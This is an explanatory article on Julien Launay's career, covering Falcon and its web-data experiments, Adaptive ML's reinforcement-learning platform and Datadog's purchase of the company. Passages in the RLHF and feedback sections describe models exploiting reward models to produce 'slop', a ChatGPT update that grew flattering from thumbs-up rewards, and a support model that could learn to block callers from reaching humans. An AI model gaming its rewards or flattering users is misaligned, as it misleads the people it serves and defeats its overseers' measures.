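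Another experiment replaced between 1% and 100% of the web text with books, conversations or technical documents. No mixture did significantly better than pure web text, and accuracy fell once books or technical documents passed 50%. This is stronger evidence for web text than the comparison with The Pile, because the team had cleaned the curated sources similarly. However, the experiment used models of 1 billion parameters, and Almazrouei and colleagues later blamed the dominance of web text for Falcon's relatively weak results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. For future models, they recommended much more code and possibly repeating selected sources.

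The same paper gives firmer support to Launay's earlier suggestion that data matters more than most modelling choices. Replacing The Pile with RefinedWeb gained 2 points in the longer runs, while replacing the standard architecture with Falcon's lost 1.2. The 2-point gain that BigScience had found from ALiBi position encoding did not reappear. Rotary embeddings did slightly better at 1 billion parameters, and neither method was clearly better at 3 billion.

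### Later work on web data

Penedo moved to Hugging Face and built FineWeb, a larger successor to RefinedWeb, which he released with its code. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset, which contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Models with 1.7 billion parameters did better when trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb than on the same amount of RefinedWeb, C4 or The Pile. This supports the case for web text at a similar scale.

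FineWeb also found that stricter deduplication is not always better. When the team removed near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots, the resulting dataset performed barely better than one with no deduplication and far worse than RefinedWeb. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately matched RefinedWeb's performance. The team suspects that deduplication helps by removing enormous clusters of duplicates, and does harm when it removes pages with only a few copies. RefinedWeb may have avoided this harm because it was split into 100 parts, and copies of a page at different addresses would often have landed in different parts.

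Another dataset, FineWeb-Edu, departs from RefinedWeb's rule against learned filters. A language model rated 460,000 pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings selected 1.3 trillion tokens from FineWeb. This raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%. All of the text still came from the web, but the selection served much of the purpose of curation. Penedo and his Hugging Face colleagues say that books or speech transcripts might improve their datasets further, but they did not test this.

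*Common Corpus* (2025) warns that web text is becoming harder to acquire and use, partly in reaction to developers training on material without permissive licences. The Falcon team had considered such restrictions a drawback of curated sources, but they now affect the web too. Two small models trained on the *Common Corpus* dataset, which was intended to be ethically sourced, performed about as well as others of their size. The dataset is therefore a workable alternative for small models, though this result does not settle which kind of text is better.

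### The Falcon models

The team started building its software in August 2022 and began training in December.

| | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2023 | May 2023 | September 2023 |
| Training tokens | 1.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Compute (petaflop-days) | 730 | 2,800 | 43,500 |
| A100 GPUs | 384 | 384 | up to 4,096 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (guessing gives 25%) | 28.0% | 57.0% | 70.6% |
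| Licence by late 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | TII's own, with restrictions |

Training the 40B model took two months, according to Microsoft Azure's *tiiuae-falcon-40b*. The September date for the 180B comes from noze's company blog post *Falcon*. Falcon-180B was almost the same size as BLOOM but was trained on about ten times as much text, in line with the revised scaling laws. The team trained it on Amazon's cloud instead of a supercomputer. One day on 4,096 GPUs equals more than 11 years of use on a single GPU, so hardware failures were routine, and the software tested for faulty chips at every start.

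The main change to the architecture reduced the memory needed to run the models. A Transformer stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has read. Normally each of its parallel attention units, or heads, keeps its own set. In Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B, groups of heads share a set. For a text of 2,048 tokens, this reduces the memory that keys and values take up in the largest model from 10 gigabytes to 335 megabytes.

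Falcon-40B topped Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models in 2023, narrowly beating Meta's LLaMA, according to *Falcon Ascends*. Almazrouei and colleagues ranked Falcon-180B among the world's top three language models, the other two being GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. It averaged 77.1% on a set of language tasks, compared with 77.5% for PaLM-2 Large. On MMLU it was level with GPT-3.5 (70.0%) and well behind GPT-4 (86.5%).

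These comparisons need some caution because scores can depend heavily on the prompt. Falcon-180B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, rose from 47.6% to 76.4% when the prompt listed the possible answers. The team compared the higher figure with a published 60.2% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, although most developers do not publish their prompts. The team discusses this problem at length and adds a comparison with identical prompts, but only against much weaker models.

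Falcon-180B was also expensive for its performance. It beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 1.7 points on MMLU but used about four and a half times the training compute, as estimated by the 6ND rule, and its size makes it more expensive to run. The Falcon team acknowledges that the two larger models are hard to deploy and recommends training future models on at least 4 to 5 trillion tokens. The team had set the training lengths before it knew how much text RefinedWeb would yield.

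They also found that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to a model's usefulness. Among several fine-tuned versions of Falcon-40B, human raters least liked the one that scored highest on SuperGLUE, a standard language test.

### Was Falcon open source?

TII called Falcon-40B "open-source" in its launch announcement of 25 May 2023 (ITWeb Africa, 2023). The label did not fit, because the model's licence required commercial users to pay royalties, which open-source licences do not (TII, 2023). The licence was a modified version of the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, and TII warned in its introduction that it differed from other "open source" licences.

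The clause lasted less than a week. On 31 May, AIwire (2023) reported that Falcon-40B had moved to Apache 2.0 itself, with no royalties. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* presents the change as a sign of the institute's commitment to sharing knowledge and gives users access to any patents that cover the software.

Falcon-180B came with its own licence, which includes responsible-use restrictions. Almazrouei and colleagues still list it among the items they release under "permissive open-source licenses". By the usual definition, an open-source licence cannot limit what people use the software for, so "open weights" describes the 180B better. Outsiders could not repeat the training of even the smaller models, because TII had kept most of RefinedWeb private.

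### Launay on data and open release

Launay's fullest public case for openness from this period is the conclusion of the Falcon paper, which has fourteen authors and lists him first in its writing credits. They call language models "a foundational technology for the future of our civilization" and argue that developers should share them responsibly, because exchanging ideas speeds up technical and economic progress and a wider community can help make models safer and more reliable. Elsewhere they complain that other developers publish "scant promotional technical reports" instead of proper documentation. The Falcon papers document methods and failed experiments in unusual detail, which partly makes up for the missing data and code.

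The paper favors data methods that improve with scale over careful work on individual sources. It also argues for spending freely on data processing, because processing costs far less than training and its quality affects the quality of the model. The ai-PULSE conference listed Launay for a session on building datasets, which also covered intellectual property.

### Falcon after the original team

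TII has continued the Falcon line without Launay and his LightOn colleagues, and some of its recent work has returned to Arabic. *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors* reports that TII built the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Arabic on its Falcon 3 models. The more recent Falcon-H1 Arabic has versions with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. According to Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family*, it leads a public Arabic leaderboard in TII's own evaluation, ahead of models with more than 70 billion parameters. It can handle up to 256,000 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the original Falcons. It combines a Transformer with Mamba, a state-space design that carries a running summary of the text. In 2023, Launay and his co-authors chose not to use state-space models because they were mostly unproven at scale.

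## Adaptive ML and its sale to Datadog

By 2023 the Falcon team had built one of the most widely used open models, but companies still struggled to turn such models into dependable products. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Cappelli (2026) recalls the team concluding that reinforcement learning was what open models lacked compared with OpenAI's. This kind of training scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to raise later scores. Launay and five colleagues founded Adaptive ML in 2023 to supply this training.

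Several of them first joined Hugging Face's Amsterdam office in the summer of 2023, while Hugging Face was adding Falcon to its platform, and left in the autumn, according to French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week*. Launay became chief executive of the new company.

Baptiste Pannier, the chief technology officer, did his doctorate in the French nuclear industry and worked as a research engineer at Samsung's AI laboratory in Paris. He joined LightOn in 2021 to help it train larger language models, according to the conference biography *Baptiste Pannier*, and then worked on Falcon's training software. Daniel Hesslow, the founding research scientist, worked with Launay at LightOn on the 2022 test of DFA, and then on Falcon. Alessandro Cappelli, who also worked on that test, started as a research scientist and later became chief customer officer. Axel Marmet, a computer scientist trained at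 EPFL, came directly from LightOn in October 2023, according to The Org's *Axel Marmet*. Olivier Cruchant, a former Amazon Web Services engineer who led technical product management, was the only founder from outside LightOn.

In March 2024 the company announced a $20 million seed round led by Index Ventures. The other investors included ICONIQ Capital, Motier Ventures, Databricks Ventures, IRIS and HuggingFund by Factorial, according to Adaptive ML. The company did not disclose its valuation, but *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million* (Kahn, 2024) cites a report by The Information that put it at $100 million. Adaptive ML had nine employees at the time.

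### How RLHF works

The company started with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT's conversational manner. In *From Zero to PPO*, Cappelli and Launay (2024) show why a model needs it. They asked a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained what to do during a stopover in Paris. It recommended the "legendary" trapsetem and a food called Kaov, neither of which exists. Pretraining gives a model a lot of information about Paris but trains it only to continue text.

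Developers usually begin by training the model on examples of good conversations. This teaches it to imitate other people's answers, which may be beyond its abilities or fail to account for what it doesn't know. In RLHF, the model learns from its own attempts. It writes several answers to the same question, and paid annotators compare two at a time and choose the better one, because comparisons are easier to keep consistent than scores out of five.

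Annotators are too slow to judge every answer during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It reads a question and an answer and gives a single score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The quantity it tries to raise is:

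```
total reward = r − β × Σ log( p / p₀ )
```

Here r is the reward model's score for the whole answer, and the sum runs over the answer's tokens. For each token, p is its probability under the model in training and p₀ is its probability under the original model. β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that at some point in the answer, the probability of "Eiffel" is 20% under the original model and 80% under the new one. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for that token is 0.14 points. If the two probabilities are the same, there is no penalty.

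The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences. It was trained on the original model's answers, and it may give higher scores to answers containing "certainly" or "delve into" because people tended to prefer those answers. A language model trained against it for long enough will exploit such accidental patterns until it produces what Cappelli and Launay call "slop". Staying close to the original model keeps the answers within the range that the reward model can score reliably. Developers can also pause periodically to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model.

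A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which part is wrong. In a list of Paris suggestions that includes a hot chocolate, a stroll on the White House lawn and a walk through Montmartre, only the second is a mistake. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Cappelli and Launay explain, therefore uses another network to estimate, at each token, how good the finished answer is likely to be. A drop in that estimate shows where the answer went wrong. PPO also learns several times from each batch of answers, because generating them is the most computationally demanding step, and it limits how far each token's probability can move before the model writes a new batch. Adaptive ML's commercial opportunity came from the complexity of running four large networks together: the model in training, the original, the reward model and the value estimator.

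### What Adaptive ML changed

Adaptive ML's first idea was to replace the annotators with a company's own users. Launay told Kahn that "it is hard to get the model to do what you want", and his company's solution was to record what employees or customers did after reading a response. Whether someone copies a draft unchanged or rewrites it, for example, indicates what they thought of it. Recommender systems learn from clicks in this way, and Launay cites them on his website as an inspiration, along with RLHF.

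The platform, Adaptive Engine, works only with models that a customer can download or has built itself. "We need access to the model weights," Launay told Kahn, which ruled out the proprietary models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A customer picks an open model, chooses the measures of success and runs the training. The customer can then run an A/B test, giving some users the old model and others the new one, and compare the outcomes. Results from live use go into the next round of training.

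AI judges provide much of the reward. Each is a language model with written instructions for scoring one aspect of an answer, such as whether a summary sticks to the facts of the original. In an August 2025 podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *LLM Pre-Training and Post-Training 101, with Julien Launay*, Launay said that Adaptive ML ran training with five to ten judges at once. People still write the instructions, which Cappelli says takes minutes or hours instead of weeks. When a customer has only ten or twenty comments from people, the engineers use them to correct the judges. After launch there may be thousands of comments, enough to train a reward model.

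Judges changed Adaptive ML's business as well as its method. Launay and his colleagues at first focused on large enterprises, partly because these had enough users to learn from. By the time of the interview, he had concluded that production data was very valuable but "not strictly necessary", because synthetic data worked far better than he had expected.

His example was an unnamed company that wanted a chatbot with particular psychological traits. Skilled people read about 70 of the model's responses, criticised each one and wrote a better version. From these the team generated about 80,000 conversations of about ten turns each, with a language model playing the user, which comes to 800,000 messages. Trying five to ten alternatives for each message gives between 4 and 8 million scored answers, a little below the "nearly 10 million" that Launay quoted. All of those scores depend on the judges,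 and the human information behind them is about 70 critiques, so generating more conversations won't correct the mistake if the judges misread what the critics wanted.

### A customer-support case

CCS, an American supplier of equipment such as glucose monitors and insulin pumps, tried the platform for patient support. AWS (2026) describes the trial, which used Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters. When a patient asks about a delayed order, the model has to send a correctly formatted request to the ordering system and use the reply. If it gets one parameter in the request wrong, the process stops and a person has to take over.

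A model like this needs callers and tools to practise with. Cappelli explains that Adaptive ML can connect it to a customer's existing systems or build imitations of them, and have another language model play the caller. Training the caller model on real transcripts gives it realistic faults, such as sounding annoyed or asking the same thing three times. The software scores the support model's attempts to help. Some checks are mechanical, such as whether a request has the right format, while judges assess tone and whether the model followed company rules. For CCS, Cappelli says training can also directly maximise the containment rate, the share of calls that the model handles from start to finish.

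Cappelli says that people who call a medical supplier are sometimes in a panic, and that the model should then pass them to a person or call the emergency services. Rewarding containment alone would count those handovers as failures and favour a model that made it hard to reach a human, so the other rewards have to outweigh containment on such calls.

The trained model responded in about 230 milliseconds, over 90% faster than a proprietary model, which implies that the proprietary model took more than 2.3 seconds. This matters in spoken conversation, where Cappelli considers even a half-second delay awkward. The speed came from using a small model and placing the servers and databases close together. Reinforcement learning was meant to make the small model accurate enough, but AWS gives no figures for correct requests or for calls resolved without a human agent. The trial was also a proof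 of concept. The platform is designed to finish its loop with an A/B test with patients and retraining on the results, but the published case doesn't include those two steps.

### Harmony

Launay said in the interview that the engineering was the hard part of reinforcement learning for language models. Pretraining needs only existing text, so it can run on thousands of GPUs with little interaction with other systems. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write answers, wait for several judges to assess them and perhaps query a database before it can learn anything.

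Many systems use separate software for writing answers and for learning from them, each with its own copy of the weights. After each update, they must copy the new weights across, which means moving 24 gigabytes for a model with 12 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Skipping the copy saves time, but the model then learns from answers written by an older version of itself, which become less useful for training as the two versions diverge. Adaptive ML's software, Harmony, uses one set of weights for both jobs, as AI Engineer's *Adaptive ML* explains, so it doesn't need to copy them. Data scientists write a short recipe in Python, and Harmony distributes the work across the machines.

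### What the company reported

The American telecoms company AT&T was Adaptive ML's best-known customer. AI Engineer cites a company case study from May 2026 in which AT&T used the platform to summarise about 900,000 call transcripts a day, or roughly 330 million a year. If each call used 3,000 tokens, AT&T alone would account for about a trillion tokens a year, which makes Adaptive ML's claim to have processed "trillions" in a year believable.

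Adaptive ML (2026) announced on 10 June that AT&T had renewed its contract and doubled the number of GPU machines it covered. According to the company, a tuned version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma model summarised calls 30% faster than general-purpose services, and specialised models cut the time to review a fraud case from six minutes to 30 seconds.

These are all the company's own figures, and they measure volume and speed. They don't show whether reinforcement learning made the model more accurate, because none compares the tuned model's accuracy with the same open model's before training or after ordinary training on examples. Launay made a much stronger claim in the interview, that reinforcement learning "always" gives the best trade-off between cost and performance. The renewal is better evidence that the product was useful, because AT&T chose to pay for more after using it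 for a year.

### Launay on feedback and ownership

On his website, Launay predicted that post-training would use interactions and synthetic data instead of relying on "unwieldy data annotation contracts". He told SuperDataScience that the labels people buy contain "a massive amount of noise", because two annotators given the same answer often disagree. He said AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. He also argued that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but acknowledged that an AI judge is no use on tasks beyond its abilities.

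Agreement rates are a weaker argument than they look, because they measure how a judge does on ordinary answers, while in training it scores a model that is learning to get high scores from it. Launay's motto is "if you can measure it, you can optimize it", and he said that models will find a way to raise even a noisy score. A badly chosen score is dangerous for the same reason, as he and Cappelli explain for reward models in their article.

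Signals from users have a similar weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it flattering and too agreeable. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. People sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them, and a model trained on their approval can learn to give more of those answers.

Bryan Offutt, the Index Ventures partner who led the 2024 investment, raised a more practical difficulty with Kahn, which is that users rarely have the patience to explain fully why an answer helped or failed. Such explanations are extremely valuable for training, but asking for one every time would annoy users. Their behaviour is easy to collect but much harder to interpret. One way round this, suggested by the 70 critiques in the chatbot project, is to ask a few experts for detailed comments and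 let judges apply them widely. Launay found that lawyers and psychologists disliked rating thousands of answers but enjoyed writing criticism.

He has also argued that companies should control the models they depend on. In the AT&T announcement he called this "owning the intelligence layer" and said it would turn the company's data into an asset that grows in value. Cappelli argues more concretely that a supplier can update a proprietary model and change how a product behaves. Both men were selling tools for this kind of control, but the point about updates holds regardless. Companies that want this control still depend on someone else releasing a good open model. Launay said that his company did not train models from scratch and that tuning fails if the base model is poor.

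In the interview, he also agreed that computing power was the bottleneck, as he had predicted in 2021. But he had moved far from his earlier work and was now "very bearish" about new kinds of hardware, perhaps, he said, because he "got burnt once". He expected photonic chips to arrive eventually, designed with help from AI systems running on today's GPUs. He thought the supply of human text was approaching its limits and that models would increasingly learn from their own attempts, in simulations and later in real experiments.

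He expected superintelligent systems within about five years, or ten on a more cautious estimate. He thought they would be far ahead in mathematics, where software can check the answers, but would progress more slowly in biology, which needs laboratory work. He predicted a "very messy" period with possible social unrest, followed by a much better one.

### The sale

Datadog announced on 30 June 2026 that it had bought Adaptive ML. Datadog sells observability software, which collects measurements and logs from other companies' computer systems so that engineers can find faults and attacks. It placed the Adaptive ML team in its laboratory, Datadog AI Research, to work on world models, which predict how a system will behave, and on post-training for agents that investigate problems (Datadog, 2026).

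Launay's stated reason for the sale was access to data. "The hardest part was production scale," he said, and Datadog could provide a continuous stream of signals from real systems. He was returning to Adaptive ML's founding idea, a year after saying that production data were not strictly necessary. The two positions are compatible because synthetic data can get a model started and real outcomes can keep improving it. Ameet Talwalkar, Datadog's chief scientist, said that the laboratory wanted to turn Datadog's data into specialised models of its own and that Adaptive ML fitted work already under way. Lê-Quôc wrote in *Datadog acquires Adaptive ML* that the company also aimed to move from agents that investigate and raise alerts to systems that "learn, adapt, and act".

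Launay said that he and his colleagues had started Adaptive ML "to give every enterprise the ability to perpetually improve its own AI". After the sale, they are to build models for Datadog's products. Neither announcement explains what will happen to the platform's existing customers, including AT&T, which had renewed less than three weeks earlier.

Datadog did not disclose the terms. FW.MEDIA's *DATADOG rachète ADAPTIVE ML pour renforcer son laboratoire d'IA* (2026) describes a price of $100–200 million as plausible, but this is a guess, and its lower end is the valuation reported in 2024. FW.MEDIA also names Olivier Pomel, who founded Datadog with Alexis Lê-Quôc, as an investor in Adaptive ML's seed round, more than two years before the acquisition. The funding database StartupIntros lists him among the company's individual backers.

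The announcement identifies Launay as Adaptive ML's co-founder and chief executive but gives him no title at Datadog. No public account of his role or work there had turned up by early December 2026.
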